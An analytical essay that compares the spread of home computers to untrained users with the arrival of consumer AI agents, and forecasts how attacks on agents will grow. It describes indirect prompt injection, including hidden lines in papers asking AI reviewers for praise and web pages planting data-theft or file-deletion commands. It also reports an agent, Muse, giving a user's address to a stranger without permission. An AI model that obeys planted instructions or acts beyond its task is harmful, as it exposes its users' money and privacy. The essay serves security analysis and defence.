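# What the spread of computing to novices predicts for the security of AI agents

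## How personal computers, the internet and AI agents reached untrained users

Until the late 1970s, nearly everyone who ran a computer did so for a living. Over the next 25 years, personal computers and then the internet spread to most homes in rich countries, where people ran them without training. Viruses, fraud and malicious downloads followed, and flaws that had been a nuisance to specialists harmed large numbers of people. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act as well as answer, are now reaching the same public. They read mail, run programs and spend money. The spread of the PC is the closest precedent for what may come next, but people who know that history draw opposite lessons from it.

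Untrained users, or novices, matter most in both cases. These are people without professional training in software or security, so most surgeons and tax lawyers count as novices.

### Home computers and the internet, 1984 to 2003

The US Census Bureau first asked American households about computers in 1984 and about the internet in 1997. Its Current Population Survey found these shares:

| Year | Households with a computer | Households with internet access |
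|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | no data |
| 1989 | 15.0% | no data |
| 1993 | 22.8% | no data |
| 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% |
| 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| 2001 | 56.3% | 50.4% |
| 2003 | 61.8% | 54.7% |

Home computers took sixteen years to spread from one household in twelve to one in two. Internet access went from 18 to 50 percent of households in four years, no doubt partly because many homes already had a computer, which was the expensive part. A survey of this kind measures how many homes have a computer, not how skilled the users are. But people who ran computers for a living were always a small part of the workforce, so once half of all homes had a computer, most of the people in charge of one must have been novices.

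In a company or a university, a system administrator did several jobs that ordinary users rarely saw. The administrator configured the machine, deciding who had an account and which services ran, and installed the maker's corrections. Users who wanted a new program had to ask the administrator, who judged whether it was safe. The administrator also copied everyone's files each night, so a failed disk destroyed at most a day's work.

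A home computer came with no such person. The householder inherited all four jobs, usually without knowing they were jobs. Leaving a setting alone was also a decision, because it meant accepting the default. In practice, then, the software maker did much of the configuring in advance, for millions of homes it knew nothing about.

### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program that gives it a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. The user states a goal. The model replies with a request to use a tool, and the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

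OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes several household uses of a dot, the company's name for its consumer agent. In one, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the shop's price-match policy, then sends the user an approval request, a message that lets the user allow or deny an action before it happens. If the user approves, the dot starts a refund request.

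An agent can do only what its connections allow, and agents already have many. In 2025, an earlier OpenAI agent could read a user's Gmail and GitHub accounts and work inside websites after the user had logged in, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Dots could connect to more than 4,000 apps at launch, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Two months later, Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*, put the number of available plugins above 10,000, including Google Drive, Slack and the grocery service Instacart, though the two figures may not count the same thing. A dot can also log in to websites with passwords from a password manager such as 1Password.

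Each connection requires a permission, which lets a program or agent use a given resource or take a given kind of action. Users can often extend an agent with a skill, an add-on made of instructions and often code. Giving an agent more permissions makes it more useful but also exposes its user to more risk, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) notes in its account of a three-day workshop of thirty specialists in Valencia.

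Where an agent runs determines who administers it. The user of a self-hosted agent installs, configures and updates it on their own machine. OpenClaw is the best-known example. Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026) quotes a description of it as software that turns language models into autonomous workers, which the user messages through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar channel. A vendor-hosted agent, such as Meta's Muse, runs on its maker's computers, and the maker configures and updates it. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every Muse user gets a separate virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. Each dot also has its own cloud computer.

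OpenClaw again leaves all four of the administrator's jobs to the home user. With Muse or a dot, the maker maintains the machine and can get a fix to every user within hours, which Microsoft could not do in 1995 for software sold on discs. The home user still has to decide which accounts to connect, which add-ons to trust and what the agent may do without asking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explicitly leave that last choice to the user. Backing up has no good equivalent for much of what an agent does, since restoring a copy of a mailbox will not recall a sent message.

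The two types also overlap. TechSpot notes that users can give a dot access to their own laptop. The vendor-hosted agent is then working on a machine that the householder maintains.

The security expert Hed Kovetz would like an agent to handle his paperwork but will not give the agents Muse or dots his email or bank details. They "could be taken advantage of or decide to go beyond the scope" of their orders, he said in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026). An agent's action is overreach if it exceeds the assigned task, whether or not an attacker is involved. In an early case of overreach, TechSpot reports, Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over.

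The other half of Kovetz's worry includes a form of attack specific to language models. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the model receives the user's request and the page as one run of text and can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. A mostly harmless version has appeared in academic publishing, where some researchers hid a line in their papers asking AI tools for a favourable review. A human reader would miss the line, but a reviewer who gave the paper to a language model might get a more favourable opinion than the paper deserved, and would not know why.

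### How agents reached the public

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that filled in web forms and placed orders, in January 2025. That July it built those abilities into ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI suggested that subscribers ask ChatGPT to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients.

The developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw outside the large companies in November 2025, and its name changed twice in January 2026, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw, after Anthropic complained that it was too similar to its Claude brand, according to ClawBeat's *Why OpenClaw Hype Faded* (2026). It began as a tool for enthusiasts. Users chose their own model, messaging channels, plugins and skills, and each choice gave newcomers another setting to understand, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026).

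Version 2.0, released on 31 August 2026, addressed that problem. The new installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and models already on the computer, configures what it can automatically, and leaves out settings that a first-time user does not need. The project stopped issuing releases for almost seven weeks to do this work. As happened with PCs, making the software easier to install means that the people who install it know less about it.

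A week later Meta offered an agent directly to the general public. The title of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated 8 September, describes the product as a personal agent "Built for Everyone", and the basic version is free. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, at first for adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans. The Pro release excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

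On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, including in Europe, which lowered the minimum subscription price for access from $100 a month to $20. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company regards its Pro subscribers as "power users" and early adopters who helped make dots more reliable. Cheaper models made the wider release possible. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much on the harder everyday tasks as GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots ran on at launch. Americans on either plan can approve a dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet, and dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). In September, dots were off for large business customers unless an administrator enabled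 them, but by December they were on by default.

The best usage figures for AI agents are for Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. A quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) describes the 10 million as people who had set up accounts, which is the safer reading. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. The two sets of figures may come from different weeks, so the ratio between them is rough. Still, a few million regular users is around one in a hundred of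 the two countries' roughly 380 million people.

There seems to be no comparable public count for dots, and the numbers circulating for OpenClaw measure other things. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post, reports that OpenClaw has more than 390,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. A star is a bookmark added with a click, and plenty of people star software they never install.

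Downloads overstate the number of users too. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) gives 4.7 million people in its headline but 4.7 million downloads in a single week in its text. A download count can rise when one person updates, reinstalls or sets up a second machine, or when an automated system fetches a copy. The only figure for running copies is the blog post's 135,000 or more installations that strangers could reach over the internet. That figure comes from a weak source and leaves out every copy behind a working firewall. OpenClaw's user base could be several times larger, and nobody outside the project can say with confidence how large it is.

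So regular use of consumer agents is probably still below that of home computers in 1984, when 8 percent of American households had one. But agents are spreading faster than home computers did. Muse gained its 10 million accounts in six weeks because its users already had the phone, email account and payment card it required. The internet spread faster than the PC for much the same reason.

### Windows 95, and a more hopeful reading

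*We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a 2025 Second Thoughts essay by Steve Newman, makes the most direct comparison between agents and the PC era. Newman, one of the programmers behind what became Google Docs, points out that Windows 95 had a very wide audience, which made it worth attacking, and that it let any program do anything to any data on the machine, as MS-DOS had since the early 1980s.

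That freedom also made the system useful. Developers relied on it, and Microsoft could not remove it without breaking thousands of programs that millions of people used. Instead, Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time while virus writers came up with others. Newman thinks agents have the same two features, since companies want everybody to use them and they are useful only because they can do nearly anything with what their users connect. When he wrote, he knew of no attacks outside researchers' tests, except perhaps the doctored research papers, and he expected the lull to end, as it had for the PC.

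He is slightly wrong to present Windows NT as Microsoft's answer to the flaws of Windows 95. NT was better protected and eventually replaced Windows 95, but it went on sale in 1993, two years before Windows 95. The correct order makes the story worse, because a safer design was already available when the public bought the unsafe one, which ran on cheaper machines and worked with the programs and games people owned.

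Agents have no equivalent of Windows NT to move to. Newman points out that secure operating systems were a mature science by 1995 and that the hard part was migrating everyone. The protections he knew of for agents either restricted what an agent could do or made attacks more laborious without ruling them out, so the comparison with Windows 95 may be too optimistic about agents in this respect. It is too pessimistic in other respects, because developers now have decades of practice at spotting malicious activity, as Newman grants, and the maker of a vendor-hosted agent can change it for everyone at once.

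Project Vail's *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies* presents the same history as a success. Early PC operating systems let anyone modify nearly anything, while today's isolate programs from one another and check their own software at start-up. Email once travelled as readable text from unverified senders, but later gained encryption, sender checks and spam filters. The web, messaging and search also became more secure. The paper argues that these technologies improved because they would otherwise have become unusable, and that AI should do the same because its customers will demand it.

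Most of this is true, and it is a fair response to anyone who thinks a technology that starts out insecure must stay that way. But even in Project Vail's account, as in Newman's, exploits grew with use and protections came afterwards. The two differ in which part they emphasize. The safer operating systems of 2015 did little for a person who lost files to a virus in 1999. The list also includes only technologies that survived, so it cannot show how often a technology fails to become safe enough. Email fraud has also continued through all the improvements to email.

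### What a forecast from history needs

"Agents are in their Windows 95 era" and "security improves as a technology matures" are too vague to be usable forecasts, because both are compatible with almost anything that might happen in 2027. If a wave of theft comes, the first will look right, and if the wave then subsides, both will.

A forecast has to start from a particular mechanism whose effect somebody measured at the time. Many things changed between 1984 and 2003, and without a measurement we cannot tell whether a given change caused harm or merely coincided with it. The conditions that made the mechanism work also have to hold today. Home computers stayed vulnerable partly because their owners had to install updates themselves. That is true of OpenClaw but mostly not of Muse, so a forecast about missed updates should cover only OpenClaw. Finally, the forecast has to specify an observation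 that would count against it, preferably one that somebody is likely to make.

The PC and the internet spread from enthusiasts to the general public as they became cheaper and easier to set up. The Census Bureau measured how fast they spread, but not how much of the spread was due to price. Agents are also becoming cheaper and easier to set up, so their spread can test whether the pattern holds. The forecast is that novices will make up most users of consumer agents by the end of 2027. It would be wrong if surveys at that date found that most users still worked in software, or if fewer than 10 million people in the United States used any consumer agent weekly while free versions were available.

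The prediction that agents will spread to novices as PCs did could fail because every task an agent performs costs its maker money. A household paid for its computer once, and Microsoft lost nothing when the family used it all day. Osmonbekov reports that Muse is expensive to run. OpenAI held dots back from its cheaper plan until it had reduced the computing cost. If those costs stop falling, companies may have to ration agents or charge more for them, and novices would start using them later or in smaller numbers.

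## Why attacks grow with the number of untrained users

A criminal who wants to rob computer users must first spend money to find a weakness, write a program that exploits it and arrange a way to collect the proceeds. Most of that work costs the same whether the attack reaches a thousand people or ten million, so an attack that would lose money against a small group can pay well against a large one.

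### The break-even point

Suppose an attack costs F to build, succeeds against a share p of the users it reaches and earns g from each victim. Reaching N users brings in N × p × g, so the attack makes a profit once

N > F / (p × g)

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the formula:

| Attack | F | p | g | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On home computers | $50,000 | 0.1% | $200 | 250,000 |
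| On agents that can reach mail and money | $50,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | 50,000 |
| On the same agents, built with AI help | $5,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | 5,000 |

Novices change two of these terms. They increase N, and they probably raise p, because a dentist is less likely than a system administrator to notice something odd. So if enough novices join a population of specialists to double its size, the revenue from attacking it more than doubles.

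N is the number of users an attack reaches, which may be far smaller than the product's total. The attack in the first row would have to reach about 8 percent of Muse's 3 million weekly users, and the one in the last row about 0.17 percent. On these numbers, Muse was worth attacking within weeks of its launch.

The formula leaves out the cost of attacking each additional person. If that cost is c, break-even moves to F / (p × g − c), and when c is larger than p × g the attack loses money at any size. In the first row p × g is 20 cents. Sending an email costs much less than that, and paying someone to make a phone call costs more. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to its cost. Spam and self-spreading viruses are scalable, but a swindle that needs weeks of personal correspondence is not.

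### From vandals to botnets

Personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s, and viruses became a serious problem 10 to 15 years later, according to Newman's Second Thoughts essay. Fewer than a quarter of American households had a computer by 1993, so viruses were a serious problem well before most homes had one.

That delay fits the break-even formula only loosely, because many early virus writers were not trying to make money. The Chernobyl virus of the late 1990s wiped data and permanently damaged some machines. It infected sixty million computers, by the estimate Newman gives, and earned its author nothing. Vandals presumably want attention, which also grows with the number of victims. Another explanation for the delay is that early viruses travelled largely on floppy disks and could not spread far until many people were swapping them.

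To make money from a stranger's computer, an attacker needed a use for it, and the internet provided several. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, many of them in homes, whose owners usually don't know about the hijacking. A hidden program on each computer lets the controller order them all to send spam or to flood a website with so many requests that it stops working. Florêncio and Herley wrote in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that botnets had come to prominence only in the previous five years, though half of American homes had been online since 2001.

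Each hijacked machine was worth very little. Herley cites a price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected PCs in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. One botnet sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. With g at 18 cents instead of $200, the $50,000 attack in the table would need 278 million users. Botnets could still be profitable because the internet had about two billion users by 2010, and because criminals could use the same machine more than once. Florêncio and Herley cite a study in which 71.8 percent of computers infected with a program called eZula had at least one other infection.

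Most of the harm fell on third parties, such as the people who received the spam and the owners of the flooded websites. Florêncio and Herley point out that a criminal can gain a good deal by sending spam from someone's machine while its owner loses almost nothing. This is an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person whose decision caused it. Owners had little reason to clean their machines, and their neglect harmed people whose own computers were secure. A hijacked agent could do the same kind of damage more effectively, since its messages would come from a real person's account.

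Attackers now find exposed machines very quickly once a weakness is public. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a test in which the security company VulnCheck put decoy servers online in seven countries. The servers ran a medical-records program with flaws published on 8 November 2026. The first attacks came the next day, and over the following 23 days more than 1,000 attacks came from just 12 internet addresses. Attackers stole database passwords and installed hidden ways back in.

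These were servers, and a home PC behind a router is harder to reach. But only an estimated 100,000 medical providers use the program, which shows that attackers sometimes target programs without a mass market. If the rough count of 135,000 OpenClaw installations reachable over the internet is close to correct, OpenClaw is already big enough to interest the same attackers.

### Why most weaknesses go unexploited

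A large population of careless users is not enough for attackers to rob nearly everyone online. Florêncio and Herley start from the fact that this had not happened by 2011. Surveys they cite found that 90 percent of people reused passwords across accounts, 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and 80 percent ran an unpatched version of the Flash media player. Yet fewer than 5 percent had an account hijacked in a given year.

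Their explanation is that someone who attacks everybody earns the average return. They write the attacker's expected profit as

(1 − S) × (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … ) − C(N)

where S is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the theft, each p × g belongs to one user, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N of them. One person's terrible password adds a single large term to a very long sum. If most other people have taken some care, the sum stays below the cost, and the careless person escapes along with everyone else.

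They give the example of a dog's name used as a password. Suppose 1 percent of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, 1 percent have the name somewhere a program can find it, and 1 percent have a bank username that is equally easy to find. A thief then gets into one account per million customers. If the account holds $100, the thief must spend less than a hundredth of a cent per customer to make a profit. If a hundred thieves try this, they all break into the same account, and the average take falls to a dollar.

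A thief who gets into an account may also be unable to keep the money, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "mules", often unwitting, who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Herley notes that each mule can make only one or two transfers, and that the supply of mules limits the thefts more than the supply of passwords does.

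Thieves have trouble picking out profitable victims in advance when such victims are rare. Herley imagines a case where one person in a hundred is profitable, and 90 percent of the people a thief picks out using certain clues are profitable. When only one person in 100,000 is profitable, he puts the success rate of the same clues at 0.09 percent. His approximation breaks down here, and the full calculation gives about 0.9 percent, but more than 99 attacks in 100 would still be wasted. An earlier paper of his, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that targeted attacks pay only where wealth is visible and concentrated in few hands.

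Security researchers had warned for nearly a decade that criminals would attack the internet-connected controllers that run factories and utilities. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 of these devices and found that the vulnerable population kept growing but the predicted attacks had still not come. Growth in N may not have attracted criminals because g was too low, since a pump controller gives them no bank account to steal from.

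The rise in newly discovered software flaws in 2026 tests the argument on a larger scale. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the company attributes most of them to AI-assisted searching. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, also from VulnCheck, that the share attackers exploit has held at about 1.4 percent.

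The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady only within 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts it at 1.4 percent for the first half of the year, down from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025. The number of newly exploited flaws still rose from 432 to 495, but at the 2025 rate it would have been about 670. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI tools, so these flaws were no more likely to be exploited than the rest. Rapid7, another security company, found that the number of serious flaws doubled in a year while the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40 a quarter.

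So attackers had enough weaknesses to exploit, as Florêncio and Herley would expect. Still, the monthly rate of flaws disclosed and exploited rose by about two-thirds. Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. These counts don't measure the number of victims, since a single flaw can have one victim or ten million.

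### What AI does to the attacker's costs

Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on the cost of attacks, and AI is making attacks cheaper. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a developer who used AI to produce VoidLink, an 88,000-line system for controlling compromised machines, in under a week. Lines of code are a poor measure of cost, but this example makes the tenfold cut in F in the table's last row look more plausible.

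The lower labour cost of attacking each target could matter more. Ordinary people have been fairly safe because skilled attackers wouldn't bother to target them individually. In *The coming AI personal security nightmare*, zellyn worries that a cheap AI attacker would. In *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda similarly argues that when the cost of an attempt falls a thousandfold, an attacker can try everyone instead of choosing targets.

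Cheap AI makes some tailored attacks profitable, but not all. Suppose a tailored message fools one person in a hundred and earns $200 from each victim, an average of $2 per person targeted. An attacker who pays a human writer $10 per target loses $8 on average, while one who uses an AI system at 10 cents per target makes $1.90. The attack on dogs' names would still lose money because it earned only a hundredth of a cent per customer. Even if AI could research each customer for one cent, that would be a hundred times what the attack earned.

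Agents also change g. A thief who took over a PC in 2005 still had to turn a password into cash, whereas an agent may already have a payment card and be able to shop. The average purchase through Muse is over $200, so a fraudulent order of that size would not stand out. Banks and card companies can still reverse many payments, so the $1,000 in the table may be more than a thief would get.

Vendor-hosted agents also differ from PCs in that millions of copies run on the same model, so a trick that works on one will probably work on most of the others. But the vendor can see unusual activity across all its users, and an attack on millions of people is hard to hide. The relevant N is therefore the number of agents the attacker reaches before the vendor sends out a fix, whereas a self-hosted agent stays vulnerable until its owner updates it.

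### Attempts against agents in 2025 and 2026

Newman attributed the lull in attacks he saw in 2025 to agents being new and not yet widely used, so attacking them brought little profit. He called it a grace period and quoted a Google security manager who described real prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare".

Google's researchers then searched an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, limiting the search to static sites such as blogs and forums and excluding social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They looked for known patterns of planted instructions, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms, SecurityWeek reports.

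Most of the prompt injections Google found on web pages were the work of pranksters and experimenters, or of site owners trying to improve their search rankings or keep AI tools away. A few were attempts to extract data. Others contained a command to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious cases rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to daily.dev's summary of Google's post. Searching web pages for known patterns misses new tricks, as well as anything sent by email, which is probably the easiest way to put text in front of somebody's agent.

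In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that it observed planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI system that reviews ads. The writer had an obvious commercial motive, but the target was an advertising platform's checker, not a household's agent.

Check Point Research found that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts it observed. Long prompts are more typical of text planted in documents and web pages than of text a user types, so the company reads the rise as a sign of more indirect injection. This inference is reasonable, but the company did not count the indirect injections themselves. A May bulletin from Check Point Research (2026) also mentions phishing campaigns that use indirect injection, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt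 Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for it by August.

Google's and Check Point's figures count attempts. A planted instruction may sit on a page that no agent ever visits, and an agent that reads it may ignore it. There seems to be no public count of successful thefts from consumer agents. The grace period has therefore ended for attempts, but nobody can yet say whether it has ended for thefts. Even so, criminals were building tools about 19 months after OpenAI released Operator, whereas PC owners had a grace period of a decade or more. Today's criminals already had ways to sell stolen data and move stolen money, which the virus writers of the 1980s lacked.

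Both sets of figures also predate the launch of Muse and dots in September 2026, so they don't cover how attackers responded to millions of new users who had linked payment cards. The break-even formula gives the forecast that if consumer agents pass 10 million weekly users in the United States by the end of 2027, at least one criminal campaign will have taken money from 1,000 or more users of a single agent product by then. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, that campaign would have to reach a million users. At $200 per victim, it would bring in $200,000, four times the $50,000 it cost to build.

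The forecast fails if agents reach that size and no vendor, bank, police force or court has documented such a campaign. That result would favour Florêncio and Herley, and suggest that banks and vendors were stopping the thefts or that thieves could not turn access to agents into cash. It would be weaker evidence if vendors kept their records private. Florêncio and Herley observed that people who lose money online rarely work out how it happened, and an agent's owner may mistake a theft it carried out for a purchase they forgot.

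## Insecure defaults and missed updates

The usability researcher Jared Spool once asked people to email him the file in which Microsoft Word stored their settings, and several hundred did. Fewer than 5 percent had changed any of the 150 or more settings, he wrote in *Do users change their settings?* (2011). That version of Word could save documents automatically, but the feature was off by default, so nearly all of these users risked losing work in a crash. It was off only because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, and zero meant off, but the users Spool interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason.

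Everyone in that survey could find a settings file and email it, so they probably knew more about computers than most novices. Novices usually don't know that a given setting exists, and those who find it tend to take the default as the maker's advice. So most untrained owners don't change a default that gives strangers a way into their machine.

### Four defaults on home devices

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with a firewall, a program that blocks connections the computer did not initiate, but left it off by default. One of XP's built-in services accepted connections from any computer that could reach it, and in August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in that service. A worm copies itself from machine to machine, so the owner did not have to click on anything. Microsoft later counted at least 8 million infected computers from its cleaning tool's records.

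Service Pack 2, a large free update released in August 2004, switched the firewall on. Later that year, USA Today and the consultancy Avantgarde connected six computers to the internet for two weeks and counted attempts to break in. An XP machine without a firewall received 341 an hour, and an intruder took it over within four minutes. One with Service Pack 2 received fewer than four an hour, and nobody got in. The drop in attempts was mostly due to the firewall, because the second machine's newer patches wouldn't have stopped people from trying. The effect across all homes is harder to measure, because routers that block uninvited connections were spreading in the same years.

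Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, was the next worm to match Blaster in size, and it got around firewalls partly by spreading on USB sticks. A Windows feature called AutoRun let a disc or USB stick specify a program for Windows to start, or offer to start, when someone inserted it. Microsoft restricted AutoRun for USB sticks in Windows 7, and in August 2009 it offered a matching update for XP and Vista, which users had to find and download themselves. Eighteen months later, in February 2011, it began distributing that update through Windows Update. By May, Microsoft's removal tool was finding 59 percent fewer infections by AutoRun-abusing programs per XP computer scanned than in 2010, and 74 percent fewer on Vista.

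Microsoft took much longer to secure Office macros, which are small programs stored inside documents. In March 1999, a Word macro called Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book. Later versions of Office stopped running unknown macros automatically, but for years users could still run one by clicking a button, and criminals wrote documents that urged them to click it. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default and no longer let users enable them with one click.

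Attackers changed methods before the macro block reached most users. The security company Proofpoint found that campaigns using macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns using disk images, compressed archives and shortcut files rose by nearly 175 percent. Proofpoint counted what attackers sent, not how many people they infected, so its figures can't show whether users ended up safer. Microsoft's AutoRun figures are better evidence that a changed default reduces harm, because they count infections.

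Home cameras, video recorders and routers had a different weak default, a factory password shared by thousands of devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) describes how the Mirai malware exploited these passwords. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses and tried to log in with passwords from a list of 62 factory logins. Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 after its operators added an attack on a software flaw in routers, so the steady population is a fairer measure of what factory passwords alone made possible. Many owners did not know their camera had a password, and on some models they could not change it.

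There is no figure for Mirai infections after a change in defaults, as there is for AutoRun. Microsoft could change XP's defaults after selling it because it had a way to deliver updates, but many camera makers did not. Some governments later passed laws against default passwords, but these laws help only with devices sold afterwards.

### The days between a patch and a worm

Microsoft published a patch for the flaw behind Blaster on 16 July 2003, 26 days before the worm appeared. The Slammer worm of January 2003 came six months after the patch for the flaw it used, and Sasser, in 2004, came 17 days after. An owner who checked for updates every few months would have been safe from Slammer but quite possibly not from Blaster or Sasser. Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

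Service Pack 2 therefore also pressed owners to turn on automatic updates. The best measurement of the effect of automatic updates comes from web browsers. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) used Google's server logs to measure the share of each browser's users who had a new version three weeks after its release. The share was 97 percent for Chrome, which installed updates silently, 85 percent for Firefox, which prompted users first, and 53 percent for Safari. It was 24 percent for Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole program. Chrome was new in 2009 and its users may have been unusually keen, but that is unlikely to explain the 73-point gap between Chrome and Opera.

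Automatic updating has limits too. Conficker appeared 29 days after Microsoft patched the main flaw it used, but it still infected millions of machines whose owners had turned updates off or never turned them on.

### What OpenClaw's default was

The core of OpenClaw is a program called the gateway, which passes messages between the user, the language model and the tools, and provides a browser-based control page. The gateway listens for connections at a network address. If that address is 127.0.0.1, known as loopback, only programs on the same computer can connect. If it is 0.0.0.0, the gateway listens at every address the computer has, and anyone who can reach the computer can try to connect.

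If a gateway accepts connections from anyone, then on a home network usually only the other devices in the house can reach it, because the router blocks connections from outside. A rented server in a data centre usually has a public address and no router in front of it, so the same setting exposes the gateway to the whole internet.

Sources disagree about which network address OpenClaw listens on by default. OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist*, a user guide, gives it as 0.0.0.0 (all network interfaces), while another guide, from OpenClawd, describes the default as local. The project's own documents mostly resolve the conflict. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* lists loopback, which accepts connections only from the same machine, as the default on ordinary computers. An advisory on GitLab gives the same default for versions up to early February 2026, and *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning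 company Censys, reported it on 31 January.

The exception is a gateway running in a container, a sealed package that gives a program its own files and network. When the gateway detects that it is in a container, it listens at every address. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so the owner's browser could not reach a gateway that listened only there. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* gives the wider setting as the default in the setup script for Docker, the most popular container software. People who call the default open and people who call it local can therefore both be right about their own installations.

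According to OpenClaw's documentation, connections to a container's published ports do not pass only through the computer's ordinary firewall rules, so an owner who runs the agent in a container has to add separate rules. A novice who has switched on a firewall may reasonably believe that it already covers the agent.

Until the end of January 2026, an owner could run the gateway without a password. The first release under the OpenClaw name removed that option, but the Bitsight researcher Cruz showed in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that it still accepted the single letter "a" as a password. The current installer generates a long random token, which works like a password, even for local use, and the gateway now refuses blank passwords and examples copied from published guides. A separate audit command warns about short passwords, but the owner has to know to run it.

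### Why people opened it anyway

OpenClaw had a safe default on ordinary computers, but tens of thousands of people still ended up with its control page on the public internet. Containers account for some of these cases, and Cruz describes how others came about.

A user wants to reach the agent from anywhere, so they rent a cheap server, often because an online influencer recommended it, and set the agent to listen on all of the server's network addresses. The browser then shows an error, because the control page trusts only local connections. The error message lists two options, a secure private network called Tailscale, which the user has never heard of, or a setting with "allowInsecureAuth" in its name. The user turns on that setting, or installs a relay program that makes outside connections look local.

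Some companies took these steps for users. The script in a quick-start guide from the hosting provider E2B turns on the insecure setting, disables a check on which device is connecting, and sets the server to listen at every address. If the user supplies no token, the script uses "my-gateway-token", a default published in the guide and therefore as easy to collect as the factory passwords Mirai's operators used.

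Spool's finding that people leave settings alone doesn't apply to these users, probably because OpenClaw's local default blocked something they badly wanted, whereas few people missed AutoRun once it was gone. Their changes also weren't really informed choices. For a novice who copies commands from a tutorial, the tutorial's settings are effectively the default, and OpenClaw's developers don't write most of the tutorials.

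OpenClaw has since closed some of these routes. The gateway now rejects visitors coming through a relay program the owner has not registered, and the switch that disabled the device check no longer does anything.

### How many installations were exposed

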